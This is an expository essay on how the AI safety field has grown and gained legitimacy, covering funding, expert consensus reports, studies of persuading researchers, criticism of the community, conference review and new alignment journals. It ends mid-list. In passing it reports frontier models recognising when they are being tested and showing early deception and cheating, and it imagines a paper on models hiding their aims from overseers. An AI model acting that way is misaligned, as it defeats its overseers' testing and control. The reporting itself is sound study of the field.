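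The applications suggest that a lack of interest is no longer the main obstacle. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a very hot topic and that academia was "not hurting for students". If so, the number of mentors and paid places now matters more than the number of people who have heard the arguments. *Now What?*, an essay on field-building, points out that nobody does the research if all recruits concentrate on finding more recruits, even though someone who recruits two people may seem to have doubled their impact.

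Donors can also influence which kind of safety research newcomers choose. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about this in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the topic "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some natural language processing researchers complained that the newcomers reinvented existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream academic conferences.

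Grants probably don't explain all of the interest in interpretability, since most recent safety papers at the main conferences have no visible link to the movement. But donors have more influence over researchers at small non-profits, who have few other sources of income.

Relying on a few donors is also risky. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed a large sum to safety and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt.

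### Reports by groups of experts

Joint reports are meant to show researchers and governments that concern about AI extends beyond a fringe. They also give young researchers an authoritative source to cite when a supervisor or funder asks why a topic deserves attention.

More than 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* describes the resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its editors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and its contributors came from universities such as Tsinghua and Berkeley and companies such as OpenAI. They limited it to general-purpose systems and deliberately left out political questions.

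The *Singapore Consensus* asks researchers to work in three areas:

- To assess risk, they should develop precise and repeatable measurements. One example is an uplift study, which tests whether a model makes people significantly better at something harmful, such as a cyberattack.
- To build trustworthy systems, they should find better ways to specify what people want, make models resist attacks and check that the finished system behaves as specified. Some should also study systems that aren't agents or that work only in one domain.
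- To keep control after release, they should develop monitoring, off-switches and ways for people to supervise very capable models, for instance by having AI systems debate each other.

Participants argued that even competitors had an interest in some of this work. For example, rival companies could agree in advance to take countermeasures if a test showed that a model could help with cyberattacks. The report also discusses an "evidence dilemma," in which waiting for firm evidence could let a danger get out of control, while acting too early could lead to useless restrictions. It recommends methods from nuclear safety and aviation, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident before one happens.

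Much of this resembles the 2015 list. Both documents recommend verification, human control and research on corrigible systems, which don't resist correction or shutdown. Russell and Tegmark helped write both, so the similarity may partly reflect their own unchanged priorities. The range of contributors in 2025 is better evidence of wider support, although people who attend a conference on safety priorities are likely to think the subject is important.

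Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the 220-page second edition, to which 100 experts contributed. The edition covers dangers including deepfakes, job losses, biological weapons and cyberattacks. The team published the first edition in January 2025 and added an interim update that October because AI was advancing too fast for one report a year.

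The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and Bengio's message on its release was mainly for policymakers. It describes problems that researchers haven't solved but doesn't set out a programme of work for them. For example, it warns that testing models before release is becoming harder because the models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Bengio added that methods for detecting and blocking AI-assisted cyberattacks had fallen behind the models' ability to help with them.

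Bengio's views have changed considerably since his 2016 interviews. In 2026 he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. His change of mind can influence machine learning researchers in a way that Bostrom's warnings never did.

The largest relative rise in safety papers came between 2023 and 2024, before the first *International AI Safety Report* or the *Singapore Consensus* appeared, so neither report can have caused it. They may have helped sustain the growth since then, but nobody has measured their effect on what researchers choose to study. The reports also cover so many dangers that an expert can endorse them without agreeing that loss of control should come first.

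### Persuading individual researchers

Other advocates have tested which introductions to AI safety work best with AI researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) reports a small pilot study in which Gates and Collin Burns asked randomly selected authors from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to read or watch eight pieces. About 28 people rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the pieces from most to least preferred.

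| Author | What the piece was about |
|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | How AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and different ways of thinking about future systems |
| Vael Gates | What about 100 AI researchers said in interviews about safety arguments |
| Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety |
| John Schulman | Frequent arguments and misconceptions about alignment |
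| Stuart Russell | A short overview of the risk and common myths about it |
| Paul Christiano | The main directions of alignment research |
| Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce misaligned models |
| Joe Carlsmith | Why power-seeking AI could be an existential risk |

The participants preferred technical pieces, mostly by machine learning researchers, to philosophical ones. In their comments, they often asked for empirical evidence and objected to speculation or an emphasis on existential risk. Gates noted that effective altruists tended to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so advocates who recommended their own favourites might be putting researchers off.

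The small differences in the ranking are unreliable. Steinhardt's piece received an average liking rating of 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, and a reader of the study calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. That calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, although the same researchers had rated both pieces. Everyone also received the pieces in the same suggested order, and someone who had just read Russell, Bowman and Steinhardt might judge Carlsmith differently from someone who started with him.

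People can like an essay that doesn't change their minds. In the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, several readers noticed that Steinhardt's winning posts barely discussed existential risk. One said that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment was a real field. The study included no question about whether participants had changed their views, and no follow-up on whether they changed their research.

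Participants could see who had written each piece, so the authors' reputations may also have influenced the ratings. A commenter suggested swapping the names to test whether researchers call an argument "philosophical" mainly when they don't respect its author. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers for such a test. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, but Gates replied that they seemed happy to criticise the materials anyway.

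The study started an argument about whether advocates should choose their material this way. One commenter feared that they would start selecting arguments that were persuasive, whether or not they were true. Another replied that it was more honest to interest people in a topic and let them reach their own conclusions than to push them towards a conclusion in one step. Getting people interested in a topic in this way is what McCombs and Shaw meant by agenda-setting. It leaves researchers free to disagree, but they may take up the less alarming topics and never consider the argument about extinction.

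### Criticism of the safety community

A movement that supplies its own problems, money and training may become too confident in its conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other.

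Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to use technology ethically. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums about the future of AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her free time. One group of people could persuade a student like her that the danger is urgent, tell her which career would help and teach her what counts as good evidence. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand how the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims.

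This description is useful, but it doesn't show that the community's claims are wrong. Most scientific fields have mentors, meetings and a few important funders, and Frickel and Gross describe such networks as a normal part of successful intellectual movements. It matters more whether people outside the network check the results.

A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that alignment papers rarely cite outside checks of their main claims. None of the ten papers it examined cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study. But the sample was very small, one person coded all the papers, and there was no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers. A paper announcing a new result can also hardly cite a replication of it. Nine of the ten papers did discuss remaining risks or uncertainty in some depth.

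Transformer reports that researchers compared recent studies of AI scheming with research on ape language from 50 years ago. They warned that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, especially when a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

Some people in the safety community make similar criticisms. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for FAR.AI, a research organisation, and asked them what big mistakes the community had made (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024).

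| Alleged mistake | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leading figures | 4 |
| Neglecting public opinion and government policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

The counts are minimums, because not every interview covered every subject. McLean chose people partly to get a range of opinions, and all of them were at least somewhat worried about existential risk. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

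Evan Hubinger, one of the interviewees, defended MIRI's theoretical work. He said researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, so theory was the best they could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. His defence is reasonable for questions about very capable systems, but researchers could already run simple safety experiments in 2017, as the gridworlds show. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, agreed that the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, but warned against overcorrecting.

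The interviewees disagreed most directly about how to talk to outsiders. Four thought that some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, which fits the comments Gates collected. Krueger thought advocates were too timid, because a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly. They may have had different audiences in mind, since a dramatic warning could work on voters but irritate a NeurIPS reviewer.

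Concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies exist, and Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. But Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and brought it to policymakers' attention.

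The usual defence of insularity is that the field has to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

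Safety researchers outside academia also had reasons other than speed for not publishing at machine learning conferences. When Krueger asked them why they didn't, some told him that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The second answer makes sense for someone who only wants to solve a technical problem with close colleagues. But a paper on a community forum is unlikely to reach researchers who have never visited one, so skipping conferences doesn't help make safety a normal part of AI research.

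## How do general journals and conferences affect which safety work is seen?

A safety researcher who wants to reach the rest of the field has to satisfy conference reviewers or journal editors. Since 2020, several large conferences have added tracks and rules that give more space to safety and ethics. The published figures don't show whether reviewers treat safety papers worse than other papers, although ICLR releases enough data to partly answer this.

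### The path of a safety paper

Suppose a team had studied how AI models hide their aims from their overseers and wanted to present the results at ICML in July 2026. It would have started with the call for papers, which described the work the organisers wanted. The team would have had to choose between the main track, for new results, and the position track, for arguments about what the field should do. Each track had its own reviewers, area chairs and criteria.

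Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe who handled the 24,661 submissions after that.

| Role | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 17,886 | Scored papers and recommended decisions |
| Area chairs | 1,728 | Managed the reviewers, weighed the reviews and made a recommendation on each paper |
| Senior area chairs | 251 | Discussed borderline papers and kept main-track decisions consistent |
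| Ethics reviewers | 56 | Assessed papers that raised possible ethical problems |
| Position-track chairs | 2 | Made the final decisions on position papers |
| Programme chairs | 4 | Made the final decisions on main-track papers |

ICML required qualified authors to review papers, so a safety paper could go to someone who had never worked on safety. An area chair who noticed this could invite a specialist. In practice, the area chair's recommendation probably matters most, because each area chair had about 14 papers on average, while the four programme chairs were responsible for nearly 24,000 in the main track.

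Area chairs had even more discretion than usual at ICLR in 2026. Someone had exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of authors and reviewers, and some reviewers then felt pressure to change their scores. According to ICLR (2026), the organisers restored the earlier scores, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. The overall relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was much the same as in previous years.

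An accepted paper may still get little attention. ICLR 2026 had 5,120 posters and 223 talks, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, so only about one accepted paper in 24 got a talk. Awards bring even more attention. In 2025, the ICLR awards committee began with 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally highly. One of the three winners was a safety paper, which argued that safety training should affect more than the first few words of a model's answer.

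Journalists choose for themselves which papers to cover. They don't have to wait for the conference, since many papers are already public as preprints. A company can also promote its researchers' work whether or not reviewers liked it.

Organisers also decide who may submit and how many papers. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023, barely a quarter of the 2026 total. To slow similar growth, ICLR has limited authors to 20 papers each for its 2027 conference, and authors it counts as new to one. The one-paper limit could affect safety more than older subjects, because programmes such as MATS bring in many first-time authors.

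### Why accepted papers can't prove bias

Most counts of safety research include only accepted papers, so they can't show how reviewers treated safety submissions. This is true of the conference classification, which found that safety's share had reached 8.3% in 2026, and of *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers at ten venues.

Let *s* be safety's share of submissions, *a* the acceptance rate for safety papers and *b* the acceptance rate for everything else. Safety's share of the accepted papers is then

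*x* = (*s* × *a*) / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 800 (8%) concern safety. If it accepts 20% of the safety papers and 26% of the rest, it will accept 160 safety papers and 2,392 others, so safety will make up 6.3% of accepted papers. A reader couldn't work out the acceptance rates from that 6.3% alone, because very different rates can produce the same share.

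| Safety's share of submissions | Acceptance rate for safety | Acceptance rate for the rest | Safety's share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 20% | 26% | 6.3% |
| 6.3% | 26% | 26% | 6.3% |
| 5.0% | 33% | 26% | 6.3% |

Safety papers have a lower acceptance rate than other papers in the first row and a higher one in the last. The real figure of 8.3% is also consistent with either case. Suppose reviewers accepted 26% of other papers. If they accepted 20% of safety papers, safety must have made up about 10.5% of submissions. If they accepted 33%, it must have made up about 6.7%.

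The overall rate of 26% is realistic. ICML accepted 26.6% of its papers in 2026, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 24.5% for the NeurIPS main track. ICLR's rate for 2026 was 27.4%, but the total includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, often after seeing poor reviews. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the papers that received a decision.

Excluding withdrawn papers from acceptance rates could create a false difference between topics. For example, if two topics each have 100 submissions and 27 acceptances, but authors withdraw 10 papers in the first and 40 in the second, the acceptance rates would be 30% and 45%, even though 27% of all submissions were accepted in both.

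Acceptance rates alone can't prove whether conferences treat safety papers fairly. The rate might be low because the papers are worse. A fast-growing subject attracts beginners, and some safety researchers told Krueger that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. Reviewers could also be biased even if they accept safety papers at the same rate as others. Researchers who expect a hostile review may post their work on a forum instead, and if only the strongest safety papers reach the conference, fair reviewers should accept them at an above-average rate.

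### Acceptance rates by topic at ICLR

ICLR is the best place to look for a difference because it makes its whole review record public after the decisions, including the records of rejected papers (*Bias at the Borderline*, 2026). NeurIPS publishes the records of accepted papers only. Researchers can choose to release the reviews of their rejected NeurIPS papers, but few do. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones in the public NeurIPS records for 2024, although the conference had rejected roughly four papers for each one it accepted.

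*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), an early study of ICLR, grouped the 2020 submissions by subject. Papers on black-box adversarial attacks, in which an attacker fools a model without seeing its inner workings, had the highest acceptance rate, at 53%. These papers count as safety research under the wide definition. Papers on learning from a few examples had the lowest rate, at 11%. The study divided one year's papers into dozens of groups, so some of the extreme rates were probably due to chance.

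Xu and colleagues studied a much larger set of 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. ICLR accepted 30.4% of them, but the rate ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. The differences remained among papers with the same average reviewer score. Of the papers that scored about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured.

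That comparison exaggerates the problem because it uses the extremes. In 2026 the typical gap between two topics at the same score was about 6 percentage points. Still, topic helped predict acceptance even after Xu and colleagues controlled for scores and year. They tested several simple explanations and found little support for any. For example, topics with a higher bar for acceptance didn't have more confident reviewers, and acceptance rates didn't fall more steeply in topics that grew faster.

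The study doesn't report a rate for safety papers, and its indirect evidence is mixed. ICLR tended to favour rising topics. In 2025 it accepted 40.5% of papers in ten emerging topics, including methods of reducing false statements by chatbots, compared with 32.2% of all papers. The advantage shrank the next year, to 32.5% against 28.5%. Safety was also growing fast and may have benefited in the same way. But a label for societal questions was among three that did especially badly in 2024. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) apparently gives the same label in full, as "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy", and counts 535 papers under it. The label combines these subjects, so the result doesn't show how safety papers did on their own. Xu and colleagues also warn that the label's vague definition may have affected the result.

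Someone could fairly easily calculate the missing acceptance rate for safety papers by running the conference classification on all of ICLR's submissions, including the rejected ones. If 8% of the 19,525 submissions in 2026 concerned safety, there would be about 1,560 of them. Chance alone would move their acceptance rate by only about two points in either direction, so a difference of six points would stand out.

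Comparing safety papers with other papers that received the same scores would test for bias among area chairs but not among reviewers, because a reviewer who dislikes the subject would already have lowered the score. Testing reviewers would take an experiment. For instance, a conference could send out the same paper with two introductions, one about loss of control over future systems and the other about the reliability of current products.

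Organisers would have to persuade authors to take part, but they have run experiments on live reviewing before. In 2026 ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules, one banning language models and the other allowing limited help from them. Kim and colleagues found that the ban had almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the other rule. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model.

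### Impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS made the best-known attempt to change what AI researchers write about through a conference rule. It required every submission to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The organisers argued that a field with growing influence had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020) points out that the rule applied to more than 9,000 submissions, whereas researchers with no interest in ethics could ignore a workshop on the subject.

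The NeurIPS rule on broader impact statements was mild. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors had little official guidance on what to write. Reviewers checked that the statement was adequate, but NeurIPS didn't reject papers for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could also raise ethical concerns about the research itself, though this rarely led to rejection. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the programme chairs sent 13 papers that had raised such concerns but had strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Out of more than 9,000 papers, NeurIPS rejected four after this step and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

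*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the statements from all the NeurIPS papers of that year. Safety was a common theme, along with privacy, fairness and robustness, but authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. By contrast, only two in 100 of the influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues examined mentioned any possible harm. Requiring the statements clearly got authors to write about social effects, but it's much harder to say whether any of them chose a different project as a result.

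NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, and it still includes a question about negative effects. Under its 2026 rules, ICML requires an impact statement in main-track papers but not in position papers.

### Position papers

Safety advocates have often wanted to publish arguments instead of results, but for a long time the main conferences had no regular place for such papers. ICML created one for its 2024 meeting. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) says the aim was to stimulate discussion of timely topics that needed the community's input.

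Under the 2026 rules, ICML tells reviewers to judge whether a position deserves more exposure, regardless of whether they agree with it. Authors must state the position in the title, answer credible opposing views in the main text and say who should do what. ICML's suggested subjects include regulation and the ethics of deploying AI systems. "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents", which ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists among its contributions, was in the 2026 programme. A paper with that title would probably not fit in an ordinary programme of new results.

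ICML's position paper track is small, with 743 submissions in 2026, or 3% of the conference's total. Much as Etzioni wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data, the track requires positions to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could show them to be wrong. An argument for testing agents before release can easily meet this requirement, but it may be harder to meet for an argument that superintelligent machines would probably escape human control.

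NeurIPS started its own track in 2025. The organisers later acknowledged that many people had perceived a bias against technical subjects (NeurIPS, 2026). They said this was partly because some authors had submitted papers that belonged in the main programme, but that the reviewers' expertise may also have been too narrow. About 35% of the reviewers hadn't responded, and the resulting delays made some authors miss deadlines elsewhere. For 2026, the organisers planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, and to give more weight to the quality of a paper's argument and less to how much discussion it might provoke.

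These tracks became more important in October 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would now consider computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Its reason, quoted by HKUST Library, was that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, although 404 Media initially suggested otherwise before publishing a correction.

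arXiv's computer science section won't post a position paper on safety until it has passed peer review. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a preprint that proposed research but reported few results, so under the current rule a moderator might well have required it to be accepted elsewhere first. The rule applies equally to critics of the safety movement, but it hurts newcomers with an unfamiliar argument more than established researchers, who can find an audience without arXiv. Advocates can still post on their own websites and forums.

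### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI went further than ICML and NeurIPS by including a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 conference. The organisers repeated the track at the January 2026 meeting.

AAAI (2025) said in its call for papers for the 2026 track that it wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", an aim close to the advocates' own.

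The call for papers for AAAI's alignment track covered scalable oversight, interpretability, robustness and governance, and listed superintelligence as a separate topic. Reviewers judged whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI safe and whether it engaged with earlier alignment research. A main-track reviewer might know little of that research and so ask for comparisons that make no sense. Authors had to choose their track at the start because AAAI didn't transfer papers between the two tracks.

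A separate track guarantees safety papers some space, but it may let everyone else ignore them. It also gives authors a reason to describe their work as alignment research. One paper that dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists under the track is about finding interpretable parts of images and might have fitted just as well under computer vision. Without acceptance rates for both tracks, we can't tell whether the special track made publication easier or only moved papers that AAAI would have accepted anyway.

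### Editorials in general science journals

Few machine learning researchers depend on *Nature* or *Science* for their careers, but policymakers and journalists pay attention to both. The journals' editors can also comment on a debate directly. In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

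The second reason is stronger, because people who study existing harms deserve to be heard whether or not AI could cause extinction. The first reason is a prediction about politics that could be wrong, since fear of a technology can also lead governments to regulate it.

Neither reason shows that the danger is small. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that the editorial dismissed the risk without engaging with it. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) made a more careful objection. Its abstract says that people expect influential actors to consider the consequences of error, and that the journal had failed to do so. If *Nature* encouraged people to ignore a real threat, the harm could be enormous. That year the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, so the possibility of error wasn't far-fetched. But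 the editors could reply that exaggerating the threat can also cause harm, including the arms race they feared.

*Nature* hadn't always taken this position. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes an earlier editorial that defended the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking after a think tank had mocked them as Luddites. *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in 2024, which gave the subject a prominent place without committing the journal's editors to the paper's conclusions. In 2021 *Nature Machine Intelligence* supported advice from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, on how to publish AI research responsibly. *Nature*'s later editorial was instead about what people should discuss.

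Safety research grew faster the year after *Nature*'s editorial. Most of the newer work concerns existing systems, though, so the editors may have had no objection to it.

### Should editors steer the field?

Organisers inevitably influence a field when they write the call for papers and choose the reviewers. It is harder to decide whether they should favour a subject because they think it matters to society, or accept papers only on quality.

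Reviewers are not very good at judging quality, which weakens the case for selecting papers on that basis. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had planted. Xu and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that attributed about half of the variation in scores to subjective judgment. When quality is this hard to judge, reviewers may rely on familiar signs of it, such as a better benchmark score, which puts work on new subjects at a disadvantage. A conference that adds reviewers who understand safety may be correcting an existing bias.

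There is some evidence that matching unusual papers with suitable reviewers can help them. Organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had measured how different kinds of contribution fared and found that unusual ones did worse than mainstream ones. In 2023 they deliberately matched the unusual papers with suitable reviewers, without using a quota. The disadvantage disappeared, and non-mainstream areas did slightly better than the rest.

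Quotas are riskier. Xu and colleagues discuss the objection that a guaranteed acceptance rate would admit papers that specialists consider too weak, and that authors would relabel their work to qualify. They reply that authors already choose labels to improve their chances. That is a good reason to publish acceptance rates by topic and score, which would take little effort, but it doesn't make a quota safer. Editors and organisers can also be wrong about what matters. An organiser in 2009 who shared the AAAI panel's view would have had no reason to make room for research on loss of control, and an organiser today who shares *Nature*'s 2023 view might close an existing track.

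Conferences could also use their rules to improve the quality of safety research rather than increase the quantity. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes one such rule. The standard would address the complaint that alignment papers rarely cite independent checks. It could also exclude work on models that outsiders can't access, unless the companies that own them let other researchers repeat the tests.

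## What can journals devoted to AI safety change?

The editors of a journal devoted to AI safety can give all its space to the subject and choose reviewers who know it. Conference organisers who want more safety research have to fit it in among thousands of papers on other subjects. Two safety journals have started since 2024. The editors of one want to get people debating safety, and the editors of the other want to review theoretical alignment research more carefully than other venues do.

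### A journal founded to start a debate

The first journal appeared in October 2024 as *Artificial General Intelligence* and is now called *SuperIntelligence - Robotics - Safety and Alignment*. Its editor, Kris Carlson, wrote that its main goal was to make safety the central debate.

The first issue fits that goal. It includes reprints, which research journals normally turn down because they contain nothing new. Reprints are more useful to an editor who wants a debate, since people argue better when they have read the same texts. Carlson also printed Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a nationalised AI project, saying the view "must be presented". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had put it online earlier that year. Someone who fears a race between countries to build superintelligence could easily think a national project would make it worse, but people can't debate the proposal properly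 if the editor leaves it out.

The journal can change what AI researchers debate only if they read it, and evidence that they do is hard to find. Citation counts would be a poor test, because people citing a reprinted paper usually cite the original publication. Replies from researchers who reject the case for worrying about superintelligence would be better evidence. If only safety advocates reply to each other, the journal will have hosted a debate they were already having elsewhere.

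### Research that existing venues handle badly

The second journal, the Alignment Journal, grew out of a complaint about where alignment researchers publish. In April 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal found fault with every existing option:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.
- Machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability. Their reviewers come from a limited pool and work in a rush.
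- Workshops have weak quality filters, cost a lot to attend and don't provide a formal publication.
- Forums, preprints and research organisations' own reports are fast, but experts read only the most popular ones closely.

Safety's share of conference papers has grown a lot, but mostly through experiments on existing models, and the founders' complaint about conferences is about theory. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), a forum post that proposed a similar journal five years earlier, gave two examples of work that was hard to publish, neither of which has a benchmark score to report. *Logical Induction* is about how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about how training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own.

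Nobody has measured how much good work of this kind goes unpublished. In 2021 a commenter on the proposal guessed that only about two great safety papers a year couldn't get into a top AI venue. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) describes a small test of demand. ILIAD is a conference on the mathematics of alignment, and about 120 people attended the first one in 2024. Its organisers published nine papers from it and put the size of the proceedings at around 25 submissions. That suggests an unmet demand to publish dozens of papers a year, though the figure leaves out papers by anyone who hadn't heard of the conference.

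Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also describe a divide between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics find alignment research sloppy and think alignment researchers reinvent old ideas because they haven't read the literature. Some alignment researchers find academics slow, too attached to credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel think both sides are often right. A journal that made each group answer the other's criticisms could improve the work even if it published few papers.

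### Forums and company pages

Many alignment researchers have managed without a journal by posting on the Alignment Forum. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but that a forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review (quoted in an online encyclopedia entry edited by Pablo, 2022).

Forum review is faster than journal review, since a reader can point out an error within hours, but it is doubtful that it is also more comprehensive. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* said that posts rarely got feedback as deep as a peer review, and that the most knowledgeable criticism took place in private documents shared among colleagues. A newcomer without those colleagues wouldn't get this criticism, and a reader of the finished post couldn't see it. One commenter, who had published in specialised journals in another field,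 disagreed and had found informal feedback on safety ideas at least as good. Both could be right, because a well-connected researcher has better informal reviewers than a newcomer does.

Companies and non-profits also publish research on their own websites. The founders of the Alignment Journal group these reports with preprints and forum posts, which also appear quickly and receive uneven scrutiny. A further weakness, mostly absent from forum posts, is that the organisation decides what to release and outsiders usually have to trust its account of how thorough any internal review was.

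| Venue | Speed | Scrutiny | Academic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Immediate | Deep for a few popular posts, slight for most | Very little |
| Company or non-profit website | Immediate once the organisation agrees | Internal checks that outsiders can't see, then whoever takes an interest | Little, though a famous report helps its authors |
| Machine learning conference | Months | Several reviewers, often rushed | High in machine learning |
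| Alignment Journal, as planned | First reviews due in four weeks | Paid reviewers matched to the paper | Unproven |

A new journal devoted to AI safety could help most in recruiting mathematicians and philosophers. Journals matter much more in their fields than in machine learning, and these researchers may find it hard to justify a year's work that ends in a forum post. The journal would offer little to a machine learning student, who needs conference papers to get a job.

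The Alignment Journal is also archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. They can submit a much-expanded version of a conference paper, but adding the proofs they had left out isn't enough. A student whose paper had a good chance at NeurIPS would probably send it there. The journal would then receive mainly papers that conferences don't want. It was set up for those papers, but relying on them makes it harder to win a reputation quickly.

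Reviewers can also assess papers without a journal. The Unjournal, which mainly covers economics and other social sciences, pays reviewers to evaluate papers hosted elsewhere and publishes the evaluations with ratings and the authors' responses. An author could therefore get the review and still publish the paper at NeurIPS. Alignment researchers could copy this system, although a hiring committee may give an evaluation less weight than a journal article.

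### What the Alignment Journal will publish

By early September 2026 the editors of the Alignment Journal had begun inviting submissions of selected papers, and they planned to let anyone submit sometime in October. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They usually recruit another researcher, called an action editor, to run each paper's review.

The journal's stated aim is to help people design a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. The editors want each paper to make a claim whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. For example, a proof that any system trained in a certain way will have a reason to lie would qualify. A finding that a certain chatbot lies in 12% of tests would need a more general argument about what the 12% means.

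Reviewers will then apply three criteria. The claims have to be correct, the paper has to improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A paper doesn't have to be new in the usual sense, so a good synthesis of existing work could qualify. The editors also want more negative results, such as proofs that a proposed method can't work or attempts at a theory that failed for a reason the authors can explain. A conference reviewer looking for an improvement over earlier systems might see little merit in such results.

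The editors will reject several kinds of paper without review:

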